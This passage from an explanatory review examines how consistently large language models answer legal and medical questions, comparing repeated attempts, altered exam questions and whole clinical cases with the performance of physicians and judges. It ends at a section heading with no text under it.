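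Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why answers vary at temperature 0, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that rounding is one cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds up to 101. A cloud service may divide the same calculation differently from one request to the next, or send it to different hardware. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

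Some of this instability may be reasonable. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The judges had also disagreed about these cases. One case concerned free speech in commercial activity and depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question changed from one attempt to the next. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues more generally that when a question allows several legal approaches, several answers may be viable.

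However, the closeness of the cases does not explain well which ones were unstable. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with the 11 or 12 that chance would produce, and the correlations between the models' stability were all below 0.2. If instability mainly reflected how evenly balanced a case was, the models should have wavered on the same cases more often. (All the cases were fairly close, which leaves less room for such a pattern.)

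Even if both answers are defensible, a lawyer needs to know that the case is close. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, from the bench after he settled a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. A model that favours one party 11 times and the other 9 times does something similar, but a single confident opinion doesn't show how evenly its answers split. Lawyers can find out by asking several times or by requesting a probability for each side.

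*Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that predicting who should win requires accounting for all the issues in a case. Answers to narrower legal questions, such as what a word in a statute means, might be more or less stable than these predictions.

### Repeated exams and hospital tasks

Exam questions with one official answer leave less room for legitimate disagreement. Şan, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025), in *AI performance in emergency medicine fellowship examination*, entered the 60 questions of a new Turkish specialist exam into four chatbots on three separate days:

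| Model | Right all three times | Right at least twice | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 54 | 57 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 | 50 | 53 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 48 | 55 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 | 51 | 0.62 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

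ChatGPT-4o was much more stable than its kappa of 0.61 suggests. Its three attempts were all right on 54 questions and all wrong on two, so they received the same mark on 56 of the 60. On average, any two attempts agreed 95.6% of the time. Because nearly all its answers were right, chance would produce 88.5% agreement, and kappa measures the share of the remaining 11.5 points that the model gained. The published kappas appear to compare whether answers were marked right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. The four models' margins of error overlap, so their ranking is uncertain.

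Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can correct some mistakes. With three attempts, it would have given ChatGPT-4o 57 right answers, compared with an average of 56.3 for a single attempt. The gain is small because voting cannot correct an error that the model makes nearly every time. Şan and colleagues found such errors more often in DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 than in the other two models.

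Recent models can be much less repeatable on longer work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests them on tasks in electronic health record systems. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 46.3%, but completed only 28.0% of the tasks in all three of its attempts. The two figures would be equal for a perfectly repeatable model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 came next, each completing 18.0% of the tasks in all three attempts. Earlier tests found that recent models usually repeat a single clinical decision, but a long task contains many decisions, and one different choice can make the task fail.

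### Changes that should not matter

Swiss medical students can sit the licensing exam in German, French or Italian, which makes it a natural test of whether models answer equally well in each language. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave five models 114 official practice questions in professional translations, ten times each at temperature 1. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 87% depending on the model and the language, and was highest in German. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores, since the official website shows users whether they were right but does not publish the key. The correct answers are the same in all three languages, so a model's accuracy should not depend on the language, even though the models may know less medicine in Italian.

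The models had to reply with letters alone, so these results describe their immediate answers. Strasser and colleagues later asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain some of their mistakes. Several explanations got the medical facts right but reached the wrong conclusion or ignored something in the question. In three cases, the question was too imprecise.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested whether models depend on the multiple-choice format. They used only questions from four medical benchmarks that the models had already answered correctly. Later mistakes are therefore unlikely to come from ignorance, although some of the original answers may have been lucky. Each model answered five times, and the majority answer counted.

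When the researchers shuffled the options, the five larger models kept most of their answers, while the three smaller ones often changed theirs. The smaller models did better when the researchers changed the question's form but kept its meaning. Wen and colleagues conclude that these models had the medical knowledge but relied on memorised answers when the format was familiar. Adding more options, or hiding them, made nearly all the models less consistent, which matters because patients do not come with a list of possible diagnoses.

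Reasoning models were generally more consistent than the ordinary models they were built from, but sometimes less consistent when the researchers hid the options. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning can reinforce an early mistake, because each step builds on the text of the steps before it. Their work is a preprint, and its largest commercial model is o1.

Adding irrelevant text hardly changes the average accuracy of current models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at four levels of reasoning. The largest fall was 2.1 percentage points, for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. With reasoning, no average moved by more than 0.6 points. At its highest reasoning level, GPT-5.5 scored 90.1% and lost half a point. This supports the reply that newer reasoning models are harder to distract, at least as measured by total scores.

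The study's main point, however, is that average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Suppose that, across 1,000 questions about different patients, irrelevant text makes 40 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only half a point, but 75 patients would get a different answer. Some answers also change when the same question is simply repeated, so a fair test has to subtract that variation.

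A misleading suggestion is more dangerous than noisy language because it looks like evidence. *GAPS* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on clinical questions altered in several ways. Noisy language moderately reduced the model's performance, mostly on questions that required inference under uncertainty, but false premises easily misled it. A similar weakness may explain the anchoring that Zeng and Zhang found, in which an invented earlier estimate changed a model's estimate of a patient's risk. A model often has good reason to trust what a doctor writes, but if the doctor calls a headache "clearly a migraine" and the notes describe signs of a stroke, the model should point out those signs.

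A model's answer also should not depend on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Kraishan's results from management scenarios suggest that this framing can shift models' answers in the opposite direction from people's, but they are weak evidence about how a model would respond to survival rates and death rates.

### When the right option is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, for instance, the option that disappeared was "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the 100 questions, and six models answered both versions of these:

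| Model | Original | Altered | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text attributes some of these falls to the wrong models, but its table agrees with the figures in The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The limits of the published margins of error are multiples of 1/74, as if they came from a set of 74 questions instead of 68. Neither problem casts much doubt on the larger falls.

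Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. Probability theory partly supports them. Suppose a candidate gives "Reassurance" a 40% chance of being right, "Blood test" 35%, and the other options 25% between them. If "None of the other answers" replaces "Reassurance", it should get the same 40% and remain the most likely answer. Being unsure of the right answer therefore doesn't justify switching to "Blood test".

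But the candidate can no longer see the word "Reassurance" and has to recall it, which is harder than recognising it. Exams also teach candidates to pick the best available option, even if it is imperfect. The altered questions may therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to logic. A clinician could not confirm the new answer in 32 of the 100 questions, which shows that removing the right option often leaves a question without a clear solution. Bedi and colleagues did not test any people, so their study does not show how far doctors' scores would fall.

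The two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest falls in score. The Decoder notes that stronger models, such as GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not in the study and might do better. The trend makes this plausible, but o3-mini had the highest score on the original questions and still lost 16 points, so a better score on those questions would not be enough to show that a model loses less.

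Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in their eight models, including the reasoning ones. When they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", all the models often chose a wrong answer. When the instructions allowed "none" but the options did not include it, most models were right less than 40% of the time. A few lucky answers in the original round could hardly explain so large a fall. Wen and colleagues expect people to do well on such questions, but did not test any people. They also acknowledge that people would probably answer inconsistently if "None of the above" were simply added to the existing options, because exams have taught them to be suspicious of it.

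Questions that leave out the correct option can also arise in practice. A doctor might ask a model which of three suspected diagnoses fits best when the patient has none of them. A model that always picks from the list would reinforce the doctor's mistake.

### Familiar cues that mislead

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. The questions draw on what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a habit that solved earlier problems stops people from seeing the solution to a new one. They require only basic medical knowledge.

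One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which usually makes a brain bleed a serious concern, but who has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible. Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists. Other questions give a test result near the usual treatment threshold but add context that makes the threshold inapplicable. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information, so the model must determine whether the question gives enough information to act.

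DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the models with 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% and o1 with 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. Some older models trained specially for medicine scored close to zero, mostly because their answers were off topic.

The data therefore support the reply that people also struggle with such questions. The physicians got a third of the answers wrong, and most of them missed the same 20 questions. They averaged 36% on those 20, compared with 73% on the others. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the same 20, nearly the same as its overall score. Questions that were hard for people were evidently not much harder for the model, so general difficulty cannot explain its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of the 20 correctly, and it seemed to follow the details of the question better than most physicians had.

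Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured the models' confidence by how often their answers agreed. Even the best models were overconfident, repeating wrong answers too consistently. On unusual cases like these, asking again may reassure a doctor without making the answer any more likely to be right.

The questions are odd, as Kim and colleagues concede, and doctors are unlikely to meet them in practice. The comparison with physicians also favours people, because the researchers designed the questions around weaknesses they expected to find in models. The test can show that models sometimes follow a habit against clear evidence, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen with ordinary patients. The newest models tested date from around the beginning of 2025, and later reasoning models may have overcome the habit.

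### What a speaker believes and what is true

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a test of the distinction between what is true and what a person believes. A doctor has to make this distinction when a patient says, "I believe I have cancer," and it matters in court because a witness may sincerely believe something that never happened. The researchers collected 500 true statements from ten fields, including medicine and law, and changed a detail in each to make 500 false ones. They put all 1,000 into 13 question formats, producing 13,000 questions.

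In the most revealing format, the user states a belief and then asks the model whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. The 15 models in the first version of the study confirmed true beliefs 92.1% of the time but false ones only 54.4% of the time. This difference is a failure of invariance, since the correct answer is the same in both cases. When a user said they believed that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, for example, GPT-4o answered that it could not determine whether they believed this.

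The published version covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The abstract of the journal article of the same title reports, for example, that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. DeepSeek R1 had lost the fewest marks in Bedi and colleagues' test, so a model that resists one kind of alteration may not resist another.

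Newer models can evidently tell a belief from a fact when the believer is someone else. Nature Asia reports that when they were told "Mary believes that p" and asked whether Mary believes it, their accuracy fell by only 1.6% if p was false. When the believer is the user, they tend to correct the mistake instead of answering the question, perhaps because their developers trained them to correct misinformation. The strangeness of the question doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the question about Mary is just as strange, even though a helpful listener might guess that a user who asks about a belief they have just stated wants to know whether it is true.

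*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes a debate about whether stories about a character with a false belief test the same ability in models as in people. Models respond somewhat to these beliefs, but small changes to the story can make them fail. Suzgun and colleagues avoided these well-known stories partly because models might have memorised them.

KaBLE also tests the word "know", which, unlike "believe", applies only to what is true. When a user wrote "I know that" before a true statement, the models recognised it as true 92.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% when they saw the statement alone. The extra confidence helped because the statements were true. But a witness who says "I know" may still be wrong, and a model that treats the phrase as evidence could trust that witness too much. KaBLE does not score false claims to knowledge, because Suzgun and colleagues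 thought they had no single right answer.

In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the study's leaders, says that advisers need to understand what a person believes in order to help them. A patient who wrongly believes that a drug is poisonous may secretly stop taking it. A model that summarises the consultation should record both this belief and the fact that the drug is safe, so that the doctor can address the patient's fear.

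## Complete cases and comparison with human professionals

When a patient arrives with chest pain, the doctor has to decide which illnesses could explain it, which tests to order, what the results mean, whether to admit the patient and which drug to give. An exam can test each decision separately and award a mark for each, but the patient needs all of them to be right. Each decision also depends on the ones before it, since the best treatment for the wrong illness may be useless or harmful.

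A case that requires several decisions is harder to get fully right than a single question, even if the decisions are unrelated. If errors are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets a five-step case fully right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To get 95% of five-step cases fully right, it would need to be right about 99% of the time at each step.

If errors are not independent, the same 95% accuracy can leave anywhere from 75% to 95% of cases fully correct. In 100 five-step cases, the model makes 25 errors. If each error falls in a different case, 25 cases fail, but if the errors fall five to a case, only 5 do. Errors often cluster because a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to the wrong test and the wrong drug. Clustering raises the share of fully correct cases, but patients in the failed cases get several bad decisions instead of one.

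### Multistep cases from China's licensing exam

*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) compared scores on individual questions with scores on whole cases. It used 189 cases from China's medical licensing exams of 2017 to 2021, each with two to four questions about one patient, for 473 questions in total. A physician judged that later questions depended on earlier ones in 156 of the cases. A model passed a case only if it answered every question correctly. The last column shows the pass rate the researchers calculated by assuming that errors were independent.

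| Model | Questions right | Cases fully right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Cha and colleagues conclude that models retrieve knowledge very well but do substantially worse when they have to answer several interdependent questions correctly. The last column supports a simpler explanation, that errors on individual questions add up over a case. The pass rates are almost exactly what the question scores predict, or slightly higher because some errors fell in the same case. DeepSeek-R1's 48 wrong answers, for example, fell in 38 cases. A doctor who got 90% of these questions right, with errors spread in the same way, would also fail about a fifth of the cases.

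The same arithmetic explains why larger models seemed more stable. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 in the study, with 3 billion parameters, got 74.4% of questions and 48.1% of cases right, a gap about twice that of the 32-billion version. If every question has a 74.4% chance of a right answer, we should expect 48.4% of cases to be fully right. For the larger version, the same calculation gives 76.2%, matching the observed figure. The larger model's higher accuracy on individual questions is therefore enough to explain its results on whole cases.

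The study could reveal little about how decisions depend on one another, because the researchers asked each question in a separate chat. Each chat did not include the model's earlier answers, so the model could not build on a mistake. The pass rate also does not measure coherence, as Cha and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a patient has bacterial pneumonia. A model that diagnoses a viral infection and advises against antibiotics gets both answers wrong, but they are consistent. A model that makes the same diagnosis and then prescribes an antibiotic for bacterial pneumonia gets one more mark, even though its treatment contradicts its diagnosis.

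### Listing the possible diagnoses

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model went through every case three times, with each case kept in a single conversation. It first had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms. Later stages covered tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

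The models often failed more than 80% of questions about differential diagnosis but failed fewer than 40% of those about final diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and narrow them down as they learn more.

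Much of the 80% failure rate comes from the scoring. Models had to select all the options that apply, and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸). Errors don't compound in this way on questions with one right answer.

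The study also reports average accuracy, which apparently gives partial credit and ranged from 81% to 90% across the models. After adjustment for other influences, the models' scores on this measure were 8 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for tests, and 21 points lower than for the final diagnosis. Listing the possible illnesses was still the models' weakest skill, but their lists were much closer to correct than one would expect from a failure rate of 80%.

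The failure rate also can't show that models settle on a diagnosis too early, because a model fails whether it lists one illness too many or one too few. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often they would match the manual's lists exactly. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so some models could probably have done better.

Rao and colleagues combine the results into a new score, which they say reveals differences that accuracy hides. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas on a five-sided chart and measure the area inside. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the chart, then:

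score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

For a model that is equally accurate in all five areas, the new score is the square of its accuracy. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, close to the reported range of 0.64 to 0.78. The new score therefore spreads the models out mainly because it squares their accuracy. It ranks them almost the same way as accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

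### Grading the written reasoning

A model can reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason, and a doctor who relies on that reason may make a mistake with the next patient. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) review research on medical models and find surprisingly few studies of how the models reach their conclusions. Most studies in the field measure only whether the conclusions are right.

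In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 20 teaching cases in four stages each. Two physicians scored its written reasoning on a ten-point scale. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for senior physicians and 16 for doctors in training.

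The scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so a doctor who thinks clearly but writes brief notes loses marks. Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many of the dangerous illnesses a doctor must not overlook appeared in each first list of diagnoses. The model explained its reasoning far better than GPT-4 or the doctors did, but its median of 92% for including these illnesses was not significantly higher than theirs.

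Comparing a model's explanation with an expert's by computer takes less work but reveals less. In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh (2026) tested GPT-5 on 300 practice questions for physical therapists, occupational therapists and speech therapists. It got 91%, 79% and 83% right, respectively. Its explanations had an average similarity of 0.707 to the experts', on a scale where 1 means that a program represents the two texts identically. The researchers note that this score measures how similar the language is, not whether the reasoning is equally good. For example, "the clot explains the pain" and "the clot does not explain the pain" use almost the same words but contradict each other.

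A model's explanations give more detail about where it goes wrong. Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, describe a young man whose lips and tongue swelled up after a football hit him in the face. He had had similar symptoms before, and he had no rash. A physician inferred from the recurrent swelling after a minor injury that he had a hereditary condition, in which adrenaline works poorly and plasma works better. Llama 3.3 70B recommended adrenaline, the usual treatment for a severe allergic reaction. Its explanation mentioned that plasma can help in the hereditary condition, but it did not identify that this patient had the condition.

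*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested models from 2024 or earlier on difficult cases with stomach and bowel symptoms. Missing knowledge also explained few of the stronger models' errors. Reviewers blamed it for none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 4% of GPT-4o's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often misinterpreted an important clue (55% of its errors), and GPT-4o most often ignored one (73%). An exam that mainly tests knowledge would be a poor way to find such faults.

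Merenda and colleagues tested 77 models, and even the best, OpenAI's o3, had difficulty getting more than half of the questions right. These scores are weak evidence of how the models would do in ordinary medicine, because most of the questions came from a collection of problems that fewer than half of the AI systems in an earlier study had solved. The finding that all the models did poorly on induction, or inferring a general rule from observations, is also uncertain. All 50 induction questions came from a single dataset about research abstracts, so its peculiarities may explain the low scores.

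Even a sound explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The legal scholar Eric Posner raised this problem about AI judges in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* GPT-4's conflicting answers about the foreman's pistol illustrate the problem, since the model produced a plausible legal argument for each.

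### Reasoning models that outperform physicians

The strongest evidence for models comes from real patients. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 79 people who had been admitted to hospital from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians read the notes available at three points and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table shows how often the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

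| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse's first assessment (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| The emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Notes on admission to a ward | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them. For about 84% of the lists, they could not tell whether the author was a person or a machine, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result. The published version of the study, in *Science*, covers 76 cases. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the model was right in 67.1% of them at triage, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the physicians it was tested against.

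The sample is small, and the model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and only three on admission. The physicians were specialists in internal medicine who had to work from notes, without seeing or questioning the patient. Nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask, examine and write down, and the later notes included the emergency doctor's reasoning. The study shows that o1 interpreted such notes at least as well as these two physicians, but not that it could have gathered the information. As Brodeur and colleagues point out, emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding how urgently to treat people and where to send them, which a list of diagnoses does not test.

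This result seems to contradict Rao and colleagues' finding that models are bad at listing diagnoses. Different scoring probably explains much of the conflict. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit if the true illness appeared among the model's five diagnoses, whatever else was on the list, while Rao and colleagues required an exact match with the manual's list. A model that names the true illness and four implausible ones would get credit under the first standard but not the second. An emergency doctor may prefer the first standard because missing an illness can kill a patient. But a long list, which only the second standard penalises, can also lead to unnecessary tests.

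On five cases about treatment and other next steps, o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference sources and 41% for doctors using GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, the model scored 97% and doctors with ordinary sources scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not quite statistically significant. Scoring guides that award points for each relevant item favour thorough answers, which a model can easily produce. More recently, Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reported that a Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation.

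Brodeur and colleagues got a less impressive result in the part of their study closest to the norms of reasoning. They asked o1-preview for the probability of an illness before and after a test in five cases that 553 doctors and other practitioners had already judged. The reference answers came from medical research. Their abstract claims superhuman ability in every experiment, but here they report only that o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, except on one heart test, where it came closer to the reference range. On treatment and next steps, the median score had doubled from 42% for GPT-4 to 86% for o1-preview. Progress on expert tasks therefore did not bring similar progress in estimating probabilities, although five cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

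### Models that follow rules more uniformly than judges

In law, how a model compares with judges depends on what counts as a good decision. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. The judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

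If the defendant's character should make no difference to the appeal, then GPT-4o correctly ignored it and experienced judges did not. Posner and Saran, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, argue instead that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. They add that GPT decided as students did, and since professionals are presumably better judges than students, GPT is probably a worse judge than the professionals.

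This argument assumes that experience makes judges better at what the experiment measured. Experience might instead have taught them to follow their sympathies and justify the result afterwards. The experiment did not measure whether outcomes were good, so it cannot settle the question. Anyone testing a legal model for invariance must first decide which details should matter, and lawyers disagree about that.

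The models had a clearer advantage in another experiment, which Posner described in his lecture. The participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. Judges may be wise to depart from a rule for humane reasons, but that does not justify factual errors.

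The models may not be as consistent in harder cases. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, models gave conflicting answers about who should win some of the appeals that had divided the judges. A model can apply a clear rule consistently and still give different answers when the arguments are nearly balanced. Posner prefers to leave such cases to people, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

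### How consistent professionals are

Demanding perfect reasoning from models would be unfair if the alternative is a person who also falls short of it. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues gave a problem like the earlier screening example to 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. An illness affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. If the test detects every case, a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

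Judges disagree about punishment even when they read the same files. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges to sentence the same set of offenders on paper. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds simple rules that predict an individual judge's decisions. Rules that worked well for one judge made many more errors when the researchers applied them to two others. Some of that difference could arise if the judges handled different kinds of cases, which was not a factor in the 1974 study because every judge read the same files.

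An individual judge's standards may also change during the day. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 study in which the share of favourable parole decisions fell steadily over a session and recovered after a meal break. This looks like a failure of invariance, since the time of a hearing doesn't change the strength of a prisoner's case, but the study observed real hearings, and weaker cases may have tended to come later in a session if the order was not random.

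Physicians who grade models disagree with one another. Brodeur and colleagues report that two physicians agreed on 84% of o1-preview's lists of diagnoses for published cases. On the six unpublished cases, their agreement beyond chance was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. A difference of a few points between a model's score and a doctor's can therefore depend on who did the grading.

These findings show that people are not an ideal standard, but they don't show that models are more consistent than people. A direct comparison would give doctors the same case twice, weeks apart, and give models the same case in new chats. It would also change irrelevant details for both. The studies by Brodeur and colleagues and by Rao and colleagues ran neither test on doctors. Posner and Saran's experiment comes closest, but it compares different judges who saw different versions of a case, not the same judge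 on two occasions.

### Whether models repeat one another's mistakes

Two advisers with the same accuracy can be much more useful together than one if they make different mistakes. If five doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if five copies of a model are each right 80% of the time and always fail on the same patients, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

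Copies of one model seem to be closer to the second case. On the Turkish specialist exam, taking a majority vote over three attempts raised ChatGPT-4o's score by less than one mark. If its errors had been independent across attempts, the vote would have raised it by about three. A doctor who consults the same model again is therefore not getting an independent second opinion, and two hospitals that use the same model may miss the same illness for the same reason.

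Switching to another company's model may help less than one would expect. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that people disagreed with one another on legal questions far more than models from different families did. Yet each model was about as far from the average human answer (19.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1) as a typical person was (between 21 and 23 points).

This pattern matters when someone averages several estimates. If each of *n* estimates has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

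typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Suppose σ, the typical error of a single estimate, is 20 points. Averaging ten estimates with unrelated errors reduces the typical error to about 6 points. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it falls only to about 18. The average human answer to a legal question is not necessarily right, so the study does not measure the correlation between models' errors. But close agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

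There are also signs that models share errors on medical tests. Rao and colleagues found that some cases were difficult for models from every company. In Merenda and colleagues' study, even o3 did worse than random guessing on one set of research questions. Most systems in an earlier study had missed these questions, so the same cues may have misled o3, though errors in the answer key could also explain the result. Some kinds of failure do vary between models. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, the appeals that drew inconsistent answers differed from model to model.

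People's errors are also correlated. Nearly half of Casscells' participants gave the same wrong answer, so asking more of them would have made that answer look more credible. Most of the physicians Kim and colleagues tested also missed the same 20 questions. Doctors attend similar courses and learn similar habits, much as models learn from similar text. Human errors vary more on some tasks, as the range of prison sentences shows, but that variation also means a defendant's sentence depends on which judge they get.

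One practical advantage of shared errors is that a developer who finds one can correct it everywhere at once, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor in a week. But until someone finds the error, it affects every hospital that uses the model, and the hospitals may not notice because their results agree.

A doctor and a model may complement each other better than two models do, if they tend to fail on different patients. In the emergency study, o1 missed the diagnosis at triage in 34% of cases and the better physician missed it in 46%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 16% of cases. If the physician also missed every case that o1 missed, both would have missed it in 34%, and the physician's list would have added no correct diagnoses to the model's. The overall scores fit either possibility, so a hospital would have to compare the errors patient by patient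 to know which applies.

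## Evidence from professional use and the rules that apply

Whether incoherent answers do harm depends on the decision someone bases on them. Suppose treating a patient who has an illness raises their well-being by 20 units, and treating one who doesn't lowers it by 3. If p is the probability of illness, treatment raises well-being by an average of 20p − 3(1 − p) compared with doing nothing. This is positive only when p is above 3/23, or about 13%.

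Suppose a doctor should treat an illness only if its probability is above a threshold that lies between 12% and 15%. The doctor asks a model how likely a patient is to have the illness and gets 12%, which is too low to treat. In another session, a colleague asks how likely the same patient is not to have it and gets 85%. That implies a 15% chance of illness, which is high enough to treat. The same three-point discrepancy would not affect the decision if the answers were 60% for illness and 37% for no illness, because 60% and 63% are both far above the threshold.

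When a small discrepancy does change the decision, the average loss is small. It equals 23 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If the true probability is 15%, leaving the patient untreated loses about 0.45 units on average. A larger discrepancy changes the decision for more patients and can cause a larger loss each time. In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, an invented earlier estimate shifted a model's answers by 26 percentage points on average. If a shift of that size lowered the answer from 31% to 5%, and 31% was right, failing to treat would lose about 4 units.

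A bank that earns $5 if a borrower repays and loses $95 if the borrower defaults should lend only when the chance of default is below 5%. If a model gives a 4% chance of default in one chat and a 94% chance of repayment in another, its first answer supports lending, but the second implies a 6% chance of default and supports refusing.

These calculations assume that people give the model all the relevant facts and then act on its answer. Trials with patients and doctors show that people often do neither, so a model's score when tested alone can poorly predict how well people do with its help.

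### Members of the public with a chatbot

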